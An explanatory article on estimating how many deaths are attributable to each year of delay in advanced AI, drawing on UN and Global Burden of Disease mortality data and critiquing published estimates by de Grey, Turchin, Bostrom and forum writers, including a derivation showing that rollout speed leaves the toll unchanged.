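# Estimating the deaths attributed to each year of slower AI progress

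## The claim and the sixty million deaths behind it

The toll of delay is an estimate of how many more people die if advanced artificial intelligence arrives later. AI that does medical research at least as well as the best human researchers (capable AI, for short) might find cures for most of the diseases that now kill people. Until it arrives, people will keep dying of them. About sixty million people die each year, so the claim is that each year of delay results in about sixty million deaths.

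The number comes up mostly in arguments about whether to slow AI down. Some people want a pause or a permanent halt because they think AI might kill everyone. Others answer that delay also causes deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that on the path without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day "of disease, aging, and other tragedies". He deliberately doesn't define superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence) precisely, because his argument does not depend on where the line between them falls.

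### The simple sum

In its plainest form the calculation has two inputs:

toll of delay = deaths per year × years of delay

People who make the argument often start by multiplying deaths per day by 365. Three daily figures are in common use, and they lead to quite different annual totals.

| Deaths per day | Deaths per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 62 million | All deaths, at the level of 2022 to 2024 |
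| 150,000 | 55 million | All deaths, at the level of about 2012 |
| 100,000 | 36.5 million | Only the deaths ascribed to ageing |

The figure of 150,000 deaths a day is lower than 170,000 mostly because it is older. According to the United Nations' yearly figures, reproduced in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), the world passed 150,000 deaths a day in 2012 and reached about 171,000 in 2024. The figure for 2026 is 174,000, so anyone who still uses 150,000 leaves out nearly nine million deaths a year.

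The figure of 100,000 counts only deaths that the writer attributes to ageing, so it leaves out people who die young of infections, in accidents or by violence. It therefore depends on a judgement about which diseases count as diseases of ageing. The choice of starting figure changes the estimate for one year of delay by 25 million deaths, before any questions about AI are considered.

### How many people die now

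The usual source is *World Population Prospects*, the UN's official population estimates and projections, which gives 63.1 million deaths for 2025 and 63.6 million for 2026. Both figures are projections from the UN's model, because its estimates of actual deaths stop at 2023. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that Our World in Data keeps up to date, also gives 63 million for 2025, but it uses the same UN data, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

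The UN normally revises the whole set every two years, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), so a new edition was due in 2026. In October 2026, the UN Population Division's home page still presented the 2024 edition as current and listed no successor. A newer edition may be available to anyone who does the calculation later.

The Global Burden of Disease study, a large research collaboration, independently estimates deaths by age, sex, place and cause. For its latest round, Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* that 60.1 million people died in 2023, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 59.0 to 61.1 million. The UN's figure for the same year is 61.7 million, a little above the top of that interval.

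The two groups' estimates differ by a million and a half deaths, or about 2.5%, because many countries do not register every death and both groups have to fill the gaps with surveys and statistical models. This difference hardly matters when estimating the toll of delay, because other inputs are far more uncertain. "Sixty million" is a fair round number for 2023 but about 6% too low for 2026.

The base year should not come from the pandemic, because the estimate would then treat a temporary rise in deaths as permanent. The UN puts deaths at 58.4 million in 2019, 63.5 million in 2020, 69.7 million in 2021 and 62.3 million in 2022. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts the 2021 total 17.9% above what demographers would have expected without COVID-19.

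### What people die of, and at what age

The Global Burden of Disease researchers sort causes of death into three broad groups. The first is infections, together with deaths from childbirth, newborn conditions and malnutrition. The second is non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer, diabetes and dementia, which cause roughly three in four deaths. The third is injuries, including those from road crashes, suicide and war.

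Two diseases in that group, ischaemic heart disease (in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle) and stroke, were the leading causes of death in 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025). They had held those places for most of the period since 1990. COVID-19 temporarily pushed them down the ranking and was first in 2021 after adjustment for age, but by 2023 it had fallen to twentieth.

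Most of the sixty million people are adults. Schumacher and colleagues count 4.67 million deaths under the age of five in 2023, about 8% of the total. *Global burden of 292 causes of death* puts the average age at death at 63.4 years in 2023, up from 46.8 in 1990. That is still well short of old age in a rich country, because the average includes deaths at all ages, including those of newborns.

Only 17% of deaths in 1995 occurred at age 80 or above, and the United Nations expects that share to pass one half by the late 2050s. If AI brings cures in the 2040s, the patients waiting for them will be a good deal older than the people dying today, and more of them will have several diseases at once.

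### The crude death rate

The crude death rate is the number of deaths in a year divided by the whole population. The UN figure for 2026 is 7.67 per 1,000 people, or 0.767%. Multiplying that rate by 8.3 billion people gives 63.7 million deaths, which is a quick way to check an estimate of the annual total.

It is a poor measure of health, though, because "crude" means that it is not adjusted for age. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) notes that if two countries have the same mortality at every age, the one with the older population will have the higher crude rate. INED's *All countries* (2026), a table from the French national institute for demographic research, lists 7.5 deaths per 1,000 people in Africa and 11.4 in Europe, even though life expectancy is 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe. Europe has the higher death rate because 21% of Europeans are 65 or older, compared with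 4% of Africans.

The same effect explains why total deaths can rise while health improves. Schumacher and colleagues find that the number of deaths per year rose by 35% between 1950 and 2023, while the age-standardised death rate (the rate the world would have if its mix of ages never changed) fell by two thirds. People became much less likely to die at any given age, but there were far more of them, and more of them were old.

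### A number that keeps rising

The UN projects that annual deaths will grow every year for the rest of the century. These are its figures to 2050, from Statistics Times.

| Year | Deaths per year | Deaths per day | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 63.6 million | 174,000 | 7.7 |
| 2030 | 67.8 million | 186,000 | 7.9 |
| 2035 | 73.7 million | 202,000 | 8.3 |
| 2040 | 80.0 million | 219,000 | 8.7 |
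| 2045 | 86.1 million | 236,000 | 9.1 |
| 2050 | 91.9 million | 252,000 | 9.5 |

That is a rise of 44% in 24 years. The figures imply about 16% more people in 2050 than in 2026 and a crude death rate about 24% higher, so most of the increase comes from ageing rather than population growth.

The death toll of a delay therefore depends on which years of treatment patients lose, as well as how many. The simple sum gives 68 million deaths if they lose 2030 and 92 million if they lose 2050. For the ten years from 2030 to 2039 it gives 732 million, compared with 600 million at a flat sixty million a year, so in this respect the usual round number understates the toll.

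A projection of deaths to 2050 is more reliable than one might expect because almost everyone who will be old by then is alive now. A person who turns 80 in 2050 is about 56 today. The UN has cut its forecasts of total population in recent editions, but mainly because people are having fewer children, which has little effect on the number of deaths before mid-century.

The harder problem is that the UN's projection already includes some ordinary medical progress. Estimating the toll of delay requires a baseline, meaning the number of deaths per year that would occur without the treatments people hope to get from AI, and the UN's projection is the natural candidate. The UN Population Division's *Ten key messages* (2024) projects that life expectancy will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. A writer who subtracts the effect of ordinary medical progress again will get too low a number.

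### Four terms

The toll of delay is the number of extra deaths, over a stated period, in a world where advanced AI arrives later, compared with one where it arrives on time. Deaths that happen in both worlds cancel out. The comparison needs a stated period because a woman saved from a stroke by a new drug will still die of something eventually. It also needs a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened otherwise, in this case the deaths without the delay. If capable AI arrives in 2036 instead of 2035, nobody can count the deaths in the world where it arrived in 2035, so that half of the comparison always comes from a model.

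The *mortality hazard* is the chance that someone alive at the start of a year dies before the end of it. Bostrom puts it at 0.05 to 0.08% for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. The hazard rises steeply with age. If it stayed constant, a person's expected remaining years would equal one divided by the hazard, just as rolling a six, which has a one-in-six chance, takes six throws on average. Bostrom supposes that future medicine could hold everyone's hazard at 0.07%, and calculates that people would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

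Treating the crude death rate as everyone's hazard gives a badly wrong estimate of remaining life. One divided by 0.00767 is 130 years, and nobody thinks the average person has that long left. Bostrom's round figure for average remaining life without superintelligence is 40 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 2.5%. The crude rate is much lower because today's population is fairly young, and most people have not yet reached the ages at which the hazard is high.

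A *life-year* is one year of life for one person. Counting life-years lost gives a newborn's death more weight than a ninety-year-old's, while counting deaths weights them equally. The choice of measure can change how causes of death rank. Heart disease and stroke kill the most people, but conditions of newborn babies account for the most life-years lost.

The *person-affecting view* in ethics counts only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom adopts it for his paper and contrasts it with an impersonal view, which also counts future generations whose existence depends on what people do now. The death toll from delay looks largest on the person-affecting view because most of those who would die are already alive, and nobody has to weigh their deaths against the loss of an entire human future.

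### What the simple sum leaves out

Attributing sixty million deaths to one year of delay requires assuming that capable AI would prevent every death on earth from the day it arrived, that medicine would not improve without it, and that the AI would do no harm. Nobody believes all of these assumptions, and anyone making a serious estimate has to work out how far each one holds.

The preventable share is the fraction of baseline deaths that AI-derived treatments would prevent once everyone has them. It is below 100% because no drug can stop a war, and many people die of infections that doctors already know how to cure.

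The estimate also depends on how soon cures would follow capable AI, and on whether a year's delay in AI would delay them by a full year or by less. Drugs need trials, which take time however capable the researcher is. The pass-through is the number of years treatments are delayed for each year AI is delayed. If the preventable share and the pass-through were both one half, values made up for illustration, the sixty million deaths would become fifteen million.

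The number of lives a treatment saves depends partly on its rollout, meaning how the share of people who receive it rises over time. A cure in a Boston laboratory saves nobody in rural Chad until somebody makes it, ships it and pays for it.

During the delay, human researchers would keep working with whatever AI they already had, and they would find some of the same cures. The toll should not include the deaths those cures would prevent.

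The simple sum assumes that the arrival of AI would bring only benefits, but the usual reason for delaying it is the fear that it could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. Each day of waiting carries a small risk of death and the operation carries a large one, so the patient needs to know both risks.

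## How published estimates were made

People multiplied deaths per day by days of delay to argue for research on ageing before they applied the same calculation to AI. The AI versions used many of the same inputs and had some of the same weaknesses.

### Estimates from ageing research

The figure of 100,000 deaths a day comes from Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who campaigns for research into reversing ageing. In an interview reported in Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, he said he would save that many lives for every day he brought the defeat of ageing forward. He counts people who die from causes "that young adults rarely die of". They make up about two thirds of the older world total of 150,000 deaths a day, a share he had already used in a 2007 journal article.

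De Grey's calculation has a single input and gives 36.5 million lives over a year. Two thirds of the UN's figure for 2026 would be 116,000 deaths a day, or 42 million a year, so de Grey's number is now out of date.

De Grey's definition is less precise than it looks. Young adults also rarely die of the conditions that kill newborn babies, and he presumably doesn't mean to count those deaths. He also leaves out an 85-year-old who dies after a fall, although a younger person might have survived it. But the estimate depends most on his assumption that ageing is defeated on a single day and all these deaths stop everywhere at once.

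Turchin, Milova and colleagues (2018), in *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*, worked out a price instead. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out where a donation does the most good, and they wanted its donors to pay for a clinical trial of metformin. This is a cheap diabetes drug that may also slow ageing. Their model goes like this:

1. Radical life extension arrives in 2100, and everyone alive at that point can live indefinitely.
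2. Five billion people are born in 2020 with a life expectancy of 80 years, so half of them, 2.5 billion, live to see 2100.
3. Metformin taken from early life adds one year to life expectancy, which is equivalent to cutting mortality by 10%.
4. With mortality 10% lower, 10% more of those people reach 2100, which makes 250 million.
5. The trial costs $60 million, so each life saved costs $0.24.

Turchin and colleagues treat five billion people as if they were all born in 2020, to represent births spread over several decades. They call this their main simplification.

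The fourth step overstates the gain even if one accepts the others. If half of a group would survive to 2100, cutting everyone's mortality by 10% at every age raises the surviving share to 53.6%, so the extra survivors number about 180 million and cost 33 cents each. That is still very cheap, because the $60 million pays only for the trial. At the two cents a pill that Turchin and colleagues quote, a daily pill for sixty years costs $438 per person, or $2.2 trillion for five billion people. Including that cost would raise the price to nearly $9,000 for each of the 250 million lives they estimate would be saved. They expect savings on later medical care to more than repay the cost of the pills, which may be right, but then the low cost depends mostly on those savings. The price per life also doesn't account for the chance that metformin does not slow ageing in humans.

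Turchin and colleagues' estimate for delay is much lower than de Grey's. They suppose that if the trial starts a year late, people start taking the drug a year late and the benefit falls by one eightieth, or 3.12 million lives. In the next paragraph they put the loss at "almost 10 million", without explaining the difference. They assume three extra years of life in the abstract but one in the model, and three times 3.12 million is 9.4 million, so the larger number may have come from an earlier version. The loss is smaller than 36.5 million because the final cure arrives in 2100 whether or not the trial is delayed, so the delay affects only people whom metformin would have kept alive until then.

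Later the same year, Hourglass Magazine's *Cost-Effectiveness of Aging Research* (2018) measured the benefit of treating aging in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) rather than lives. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. It assumes a treatment that gives 60-year-olds the disease burden that 50-year-olds have today, 70-year-olds the burden of 60-year-olds, and so on. The gain at each age is the difference between the two burdens times the number of people of that age. The gains add up to 176.8 million DALYs a year, give or take 30 million, or about a quarter of the burden of all age-related disease. The author deliberately ignored any extension of life and called the result a conservative estimate.

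A reader of Hourglass Magazine replied with a far larger figure, based on longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life for each year that passes. The reader wrote that reaching this point one year sooner would save 36.5 million lives of 1,000 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) each. The 36.5 million is de Grey's daily figure times 365. The 1,000 comes from supposing that, once ageing is gone, everyone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, about the risk that people in their twenties face now.

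The product is 36.5 billion QALYs for a single year. The ten-year postponement of disease in the first calculation would take more than two centuries to reach that total. The two estimates hardly differ in the number of old and ill people they use. Almost all of the gap comes from the assumption that a person saved from ageing by medicine lives another thousand years. If each person lived twenty more good years instead, the same 36.5 million lives would come to 730 million QALYs, one fiftieth as much.

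### A price for one second

The latest ageing estimate appeared in August 2026, in an argument that donors could reasonably give to ageing research instead of buying mosquito nets. Its author divides 100,000 deaths a day by the 86,400 seconds in a day and gets slightly more than one death per second. A donation that brings the defeat of ageing forward by one second would therefore save about one person. Charities that hand out nets against malaria prevent a death for around $5,500, so ageing research does as well as the nets if $5,500 brings the defeat of ageing forward by one second.

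The author justifies the figure of $5,500 per second by working backwards from a larger sum. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, which at $5,500 each cost $173.4 billion. The author argues that spending that much more on research would surely bring the defeat of ageing at least a year closer, and that anyone who accepts this should also accept that $5,500 brings it a second closer.

The second claim follows from the first only if the time gained is strictly proportional to the money spent. Research often has thresholds: a $60 million trial gives no answer if it receives only $5,500. It can also have diminishing returns, so that the first few thousand dollars gain more than one second and the last few billion gain very little time. The first claim is also a guess, because nobody has observed what happens when a field receives $173.4 billion. Hourglass Magazine put yearly spending on ageing research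 at between $1.8 billion and $4.5 billion, so that sum equals 39 to 96 years of spending at that rate.

The author considers that the true price might be sixty times higher, or $330,000 a second, but argues that research would still be as cost-effective as the nets because each person saved from ageing might live another 6,000 years. The assumed length of life after the cure is then the main input, as it was for the estimate of 36.5 billion QALYs.

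### The same sum applied to AI

In 2023, campaigners were calling for a moratorium on the most powerful AI systems, and some people objected that patients with terminal illnesses might not live to see the end of it. One writer, who herself wanted AI development to go much more slowly, took the objection seriously and set out the harm a slowdown would do. She started from 150,000 deaths a day, nearly all of them preventable in some sense with good enough medicine.

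She did not multiply this by 365, which would give 55 million a year, but she did explain how AI might speed up medicine. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. If AI could do their work, it might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions, so a cure for cancer that might have been expected in 2200 could arrive within years of such AI. The estimate therefore depends on whether a shortage of researchers is what holds medicine back. Readers immediately objected that trials and manufacturing take time too. She thought faster AI might be the best chance for her grandparents, who were in their nineties, but she still favoured slowing down because she thought the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe was too high.

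That makes her figure a cost she was prepared to accept. People who quote deaths per day do not all want to go faster.

*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* estimates the benefit of delay instead of the deaths attributed to it. It starts with an estimate from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that $300 million saves about 30,000 lives. That is $10,000 a life, or very roughly $0.50 for each day of life. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, delaying it by a day gives ten billion people a 10% chance of one extra day. That is a billion days of life in expectation, worth about $0.5 billion.

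This calculation leaves out any deaths that AI cures might prevent, while de Grey's leaves out the risk of catastrophe. At the same $10,000 a life, preventing the 170,000 deaths that occur on an ordinary day would be worth $1.7 billion. So if AI would have prevented more than about 30% of those deaths, the day's delay does more harm than good by this accounting. The comparison is rough because charities save mostly young children, while most people who die on an ordinary day are adults. It also counts only the benefit of postponing extinction, not any reduction in its likelihood.

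A writer in another forum debate assumed that annual deaths would rise from 63 million now to 74 million in 2035. Using an average of 68 million a year, he concluded that a ten-year pause would kill 680 million people, or 8.3% of everyone alive. He weighed this against a fall in the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. A rising death count is better than a flat 60 million a year, but he counted deaths over the next ten years instead of the ten years after AI would otherwise have arrived, which are the years when a pause would deprive patients of its help. If AI would have arrived in 2035, those years run from 2035 to 2044, when the UN expects between 74 and 86 million deaths a year, and the total would be around 800 million.

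The world's crude death rate is 0.767% a year. People in the same debates sometimes round this up to 1% and attribute the deaths of 1% of the world's population to each year of delay. The rounding adds about 19 million deaths per year of delay.

### A ten-year pause, line by line

*Guys I might be an e/acc*, from late 2025, contains the most complete of the informal calculations. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible.) It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a then-new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. It mostly agrees with the book but questions how much to support a pause. It shows the guesses and arithmetic behind its estimate, which makes the estimate unusually easy to check.

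One published estimate assumes 60 million deaths a year, a world population of 8 billion, and 40 years until AGI. It also assumes that a pause would add ten years to that wait and halve the risk of extinction. It calculates expected deaths from extinction by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die.

| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AGI | 40 | 50 |
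| Deaths before AGI | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Chance that AGI kills everyone | 10% | 5% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 0.8 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Total expected deaths | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

The pause leads to 200 million more deaths. The original contains a slip in the formula for deaths from extinction after a pause. The author writes it as F × D, where F is the 5% risk and D is the 50 years until AGI, which gives two and a half years instead of a number of deaths. He means F × G, where G is the world population, and he evidently calculated it that way, because his 400 million is correct. The slip doesn't affect the result, but anyone who copies the formulas into a spreadsheet will get a wrong figure.

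Much of the calculation turns out to be unnecessary. The 2.4 billion deaths in the first 40 years occur with or without the pause, so they cancel, and what remains is:

extra deaths = (60 million × 10 years) − (5% × 8 billion) = 600 million − 400 million = 200 million

The guess that AGI is 40 years away doesn't affect the estimate, because annual deaths are held constant. It would matter if deaths rose. AGI in 40 years would arrive in about 2065, and even at the annual number of deaths the UN projects for 2050, ten years of deaths would total 919 million. Subtracting 5 per cent of the larger population, about 480 million people, gives a net loss of about 440 million lives from the pause, more than twice the original figure.

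A commenter objected that 200 million is only about 6% of the total, so tiny errors could reverse the answer. Most of that total is the same on both sides, so the fair comparison is between the 600 million deaths the pause would cause and the 400 million it would prevent, which are not especially close. But the commenter is right that the answer could reverse, because both figures rest on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The two sides balance when the pause cuts extinction risk by 7.5 percentage points (600 million divided by 8 billion). The author assumed a cut of 5 points. Had he started from a 20% risk and halved it, the pause would have saved a net 200 million lives.

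He also assumes that nobody dies after AGI arrives, provided it doesn't kill everyone. He confirmed in the comments that he assumed this for simplicity, and said he didn't expect a cure for mortality to take more than ten years. If cures came ten years after AGI with or without the pause, the wait would push back both dates equally, and the pause would still add ten years of deaths.

The case against this pause depends, though, on the author's simplifying assumption that the cures would prevent all deaths. Another commenter asked what would happen if mortality only halved. Without a pause, 300 million people would then still die over the ten years, so the pause would add 300 million deaths rather than 600 million. Since it would also save 400 million people from extinction, it would come out ahead by roughly 100 million lives. The pause saves lives on net if AGI prevents less than about two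 thirds of deaths.

After the death count, he adds a second calculation about what he would personally do. He would spend 1,000 "effort units" to cut by 1% the chance of 200 million people dying, but only 10 to cut by 1% the chance that humanity peacefully dies out. Scaled up, that gives 100,000 units for avoiding the pause and 50 for avoiding extinction. The first calculation already includes the deaths from extinction, so the 50 units reflect only the value he places on humanity having a future. A reader would have to value that future 2,000 times as highly as he does to reverse the outcome. He invites people who disagree to enter their own numbers.

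His conclusion is much milder than his title. By the end of the discussion he called himself "extremely weakly against" a pause and said he had mainly learned how unsure he was. Several commenters thought he should have counted years of life instead of deaths, because under his method a ten-year postponement of certain extinction counts as 600 million extra deaths and no benefit.

### Figures from 2026

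The models in Bostrom's February 2026 working paper compare life expectancy with and without superintelligence, and do not estimate deaths per year. Bostrom gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day but never converts it into a yearly toll.

One can still calculate the toll his assumptions imply. At his constant annual death rate of 0.07%, 5.8 million people in a population of 8.3 billion would still die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Subtracting these from the 63.6 million deaths projected for 2026 leaves about 58 million that a year's delay would add, provided that everyone received the treatments at once. His is the only estimate here that includes both a death rate after the cure and a current count of deaths, so it is the easiest to adjust.

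Later in 2026, a researcher who works on preserving the brains of dying people responded to a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that most human disease could be curable in five to ten years. The researcher wrote that if AI's medical benefits came a year sooner, over 60 million more people might be alive to enjoy them. This estimate again multiplies 170,000 deaths a day by 365 days.

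The researcher called the scenario a big assumption, and his figure of 60 million includes deaths from war and accidents, although he was writing about disease. Instead of speeding up AI, he proposed preserving people who would otherwise die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine could revive them, so that nobody would need to risk rushing AI for their sake. If that worked, delay would lead to fewer deaths among people with access to preservation.

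In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. No new estimates of the deaths a slowdown would cause seem to have appeared in reply by early October, though some replies mentioned harm to patients. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) warns of missed diagnoses and delayed tools, and complains that people lump medical software together with the frontier models that worry Amodei. It points out that American regulators had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. The distinction matters for any estimate of deaths, because a slowdown that spared such tools would cause fewer deaths than one that stopped them all.

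*Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také* (roughly, "Slowing AI is unethical, but so is racing without rules"), published in the Czech daily Hospodářské noviny, argues that much of the harm from slower AI falls on the poorest. Its opening example is a tutoring programme for secondary-school pupils in Nigeria, so the harm it describes includes more than deaths.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) gives a formula for how a pause changes the accumulated risk of catastrophe. In the formula, existing systems remain dangerous during the pause, but safety research reduces the danger each month, and AI developed after the pause is safer too. The formula has no term for people who die of disease during the pause.

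### The estimates side by side

None of these death tolls seems to have been peer-reviewed. Turchin and colleagues' paper is a numbered draft, Bostrom's is marked as version 1.0 of a working paper, and the rest come from interviews, magazines and forum posts. De Grey published his two-thirds share in an academic journal, but it describes how people die now, not how many of them faster research would save. Bostrom lists several formal models by economists of when to develop dangerous technology. As he describes them, they calculate the best timing or the largest acceptable risk, not deaths per year of delay.

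| Author | Date | Deaths counted | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey, in Big Think | Share of deaths from 2007 | 100,000 a day, from ageing | 100,000 lives for each day sooner | Time for cures to spread |
| Turchin and colleagues | 2018 | People who would die shortly before 2100 | $0.24 per life; 3.12 million lives per year of delay | Cost of the pills; chance that the drug fails |
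| Reader of Hourglass Magazine | About 2019 | 36.5 million a year, from ageing | 36.5 billion QALYs for each year sooner | Any limit on life after the cure except a constant small risk |
| Writer who favoured slowing AI | 2023 | 150,000 a day, all causes | No yearly total; 55 million if multiplied out | Share that AI would really prevent |
| Forum debater | About 2025 | 68 million a year, all causes | 680 million for a ten-year pause | Deaths that continue after AI; the later years in which the loss would fall |
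| *Guys I might be an e/acc* | Late 2025 | 60 million a year, all causes | 200 million net for a ten-year pause | Deaths after AGI; growth in yearly deaths |
| Bostrom | February 2026 | 170,000 a day, all causes | No yearly total; about 58 million on his assumptions | Time for treatments to reach everyone |
| Advocate of donations to ageing research | August 2026 | 100,000 a day, from ageing | $5,500 per second, $173.4 billion per year | Thresholds and diminishing returns in research |
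| Brain-preservation researcher | Second half of 2026 | 170,000 a day, all causes | Over 60 million for twelve months | Deaths that no medicine prevents |

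## From a year's delay to a number of deaths: the comparison and adoption speed

Most published estimates multiply deaths per year by years of delay, as if everyone received the cure on the day it appeared. Real treatments take years or decades to reach people, but under simple assumptions a slow rollout doesn't change the total number of deaths caused by a delay.

### Two curves of deaths

The toll of delay is the area between two curves on a graph of annual deaths over time. The first curve shows deaths if capable AI arrives on time. It starts at the baseline level and falls as people get the new treatments. The second curve shows deaths if AI arrives late. It has the same shape but is shifted right by the number of extra years patients wait for treatment, which may be less than the delay to AI itself.

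Epidemiologists often count averted deaths by measuring the area between two curves, one showing deaths with an intervention and the other showing deaths without it. *Estimating vaccine effectiveness against SARS-CoV-2 infection, hospitalization and death from ecologic data* plots COVID-19 deaths in Costa Rica with and without vaccination for three age groups. The area between the curves is 15 deaths for people aged 20 to 59, 155 for those aged 60 to 74, and 451 for those aged 75 and over. Few people in the youngest group had received the vaccine, so their two curves almost coincide.

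The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same construction in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* for the whole future of humanity, with the value achieved at each moment in place of deaths. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, he describes a year of faster progress as shifting the entire curve one year to the left, so a year's delay shifts it to the right.

### Why a slow rollout gives the same total

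The derivation needs four quantities:

- B is baseline deaths per year, which stay constant for now.
- s is the preventable share.
- D is the number of years by which treatments are late.
- a(t) is coverage t years after the on-time launch, meaning the share of people who need the treatments and actually get them. It starts at 0 and ends at 1.

In the on-time world, deaths in year t are B × (1 − s × a(t)). In the delayed world people reach each level of coverage D years later, so deaths are B × (1 − s × a(t − D)). The gap between the curves in any one year is therefore

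B × s × (a(t) − a(t − D))

To get the toll, add up the gap over all years until everyone has the treatments in both worlds. The delayed world goes through exactly the same sequence of coverage levels as the on-time world, but it starts D years later. By the end it has missed D years, and the years it has missed are years at full coverage. So the coverage terms add up to D, and

toll = B × s × D

The rollout curve a(t) has dropped out. It could be a straight line, an S-shape or a single jump.

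With 62 million baseline deaths a year, about the UN's total for 2023, and an illustrative preventable share of 80%, treatments would prevent 49.6 million deaths a year once everyone had them. If everyone got them at once, a one-year delay would add 49.6 million deaths, all in a single year.

Now suppose that coverage rises by 5 percentage points at the start of each year and reaches everyone in the twentieth year.

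| Year | Coverage, on time | Deaths, on time | Coverage, one year late | Deaths, one year late | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59.52 million | 0% | 62.00 million | 2.48 million |
| 2 | 10% | 57.04 million | 5% | 59.52 million | 2.48 million |
| 10 | 50% | 37.20 million | 45% | 39.68 million | 2.48 million |
| 20 | 100% | 12.40 million | 95% | 14.88 million | 2.48 million |
| 21 | 100% | 12.40 million | 100% | 12.40 million | 0 |

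The delayed world is always 5 points behind, which results in 2.48 million more deaths a year. Over twenty years, that adds up to 49.6 million, the same as before.

In this example, the slow rollout still leads to 471 million more deaths than instant adoption would. Those people die whether AI is late or not, so they don't count towards the deaths attributed to the delay. Shortening the rollout from 20 years to 18 would save 49.6 million people, as many as getting the AI a year sooner, so faster adoption is another way to prevent these deaths.

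### When adoption speed changes the total

The result holds only if deaths are counted until the rollout finishes. Over the first ten years of the example, the delay adds only 24.8 million deaths, and the other half come in the second decade. For a one-year delay, the toll up to any year is 49.6 million times the coverage that the on-time world has reached by then. If coverage starts slowly and is 20% after ten years, the ten-year toll is 9.9 million.

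A very long counting period causes the opposite problem, because the formula ignores the later deaths of the people a treatment saves. For example, *Long-Term Costs and Health Impact of Continued Global Fund Support* compares continuing HIV treatment for the patients who were on it in 2011 with stopping it. Continuing averts 860,000 deaths in 2012 and fewer in each later year. Between 2018 and 2020, more of these patients die with treatment than without it, because without it nearly all of them would already be dead.

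The same thing would happen with cures from AI unless they left people with almost no risk of death. If a treatment gives a 75-year-old ten more years, the on-time world has one fewer death now and one more ten years later. With a twenty-year rollout, some of the first people saved would die before the last people got the treatment. Subtracting total deaths over a long period therefore gives less than 49.6 million, so that figure is best read as the number of people who die because they didn't get a treatment they would otherwise have had. Counting years of life accounts better for deaths that are only postponed.

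Baseline deaths also change during a real rollout, and the UN projects that they will rise. If treatments arrive in 2030 and everyone gets them at once, a one-year delay causes 54.2 million extra deaths, 80% of that year's 67.8 million. If the rollout takes from 2030 to 2049, the extra deaths are spread across years with a higher average baseline, about 79 million, and total 63.4 million. On UN figures, the slower rollout therefore raises the deaths from a one-year delay by about 17%. The effect would reverse if ordinary medicine brought baseline deaths down over the same years.

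In an epidemic, the baseline can change within weeks. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* models Rio de Janeiro, where 189 people died of COVID-19 on the day vaccination became available. Vaccinating about 25% faster and starting ten days earlier would have prevented about 15,100 deaths, and starting thirty days earlier at that faster pace would have prevented about 31,700. The additional twenty days would therefore have prevented about 16,500 deaths, or more than 800 a day, several times the daily deaths when vaccination began. Multiplying the death rate at that time by the days of delay would have given far too low a figure, because most of the epidemic's deaths were still to come.

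In the derivation, the rollout has the same shape in the delayed world as in the on-time world. A delay could easily change that. Suppose governments used the extra year to train staff and build factories, so that treatments reached everyone in 18 years instead of 20. The faster rollout would then prevent as many deaths as the late start caused, and the toll would be zero. If the rollout stretched to 25 years, perhaps because the money had gone elsewhere, a one-year delay would result in 174 million deaths, most of them due to the slower rollout.

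South Africa's HIV treatment programme shows how many deaths a late and slow rollout can fail to prevent. The public programme began only in 2004, and Thabo Mbeki's government held it back at first. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, compared actual adult HIV deaths with two alternatives. In one, there was no treatment. In the other, the country adopted WHO guidelines as soon as they appeared and most diagnosed patients started treatment promptly. Without treatment, annual deaths would have reached 376,000 in 2014, compared with an actual 95,000. Between 2000 and 2014 the programme averted 1.72 million deaths, and a prompt rollout would have averted 2.20 million.

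The comparison doesn't show how much of the 480,000 shortfall comes from patients starting treatment late and how much from too few starting at all. It also leaves out some of South Africa's losses, because the prompt rollout in the model reaches high uptake only from 2004. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* cites an estimate for the earlier years, which puts the loss from the lack of a timely programme at more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005. The two numbers cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

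Even the baseline was uncertain in South Africa. *HAART* (2005), an article named after the combination therapy for HIV, gives an estimate of 370,000 AIDS deaths in 2003. In the model that Johnson and colleagues fitted to death registrations, adult HIV deaths never exceed 231,000 a year. When they fitted it only to surveys of how many people had HIV, it produced 69% too many deaths for 2014.

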